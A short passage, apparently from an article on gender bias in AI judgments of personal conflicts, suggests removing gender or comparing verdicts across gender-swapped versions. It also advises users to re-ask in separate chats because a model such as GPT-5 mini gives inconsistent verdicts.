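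A developer could have a second model remove gender from the description of a conflict before the main model judges it. This would prevent unequal verdicts based on gender alone, but it would also hide gender in cases where it may matter, such as threats from a physically stronger partner. A safer option might be to judge both versions and look more closely whenever the verdicts differ.

Users can try the same thing by swapping the genders in their own story and asking again. They should ask several times in separate chats, because a model like GPT-5 mini sometimes changes its verdict even when the story stays the same.
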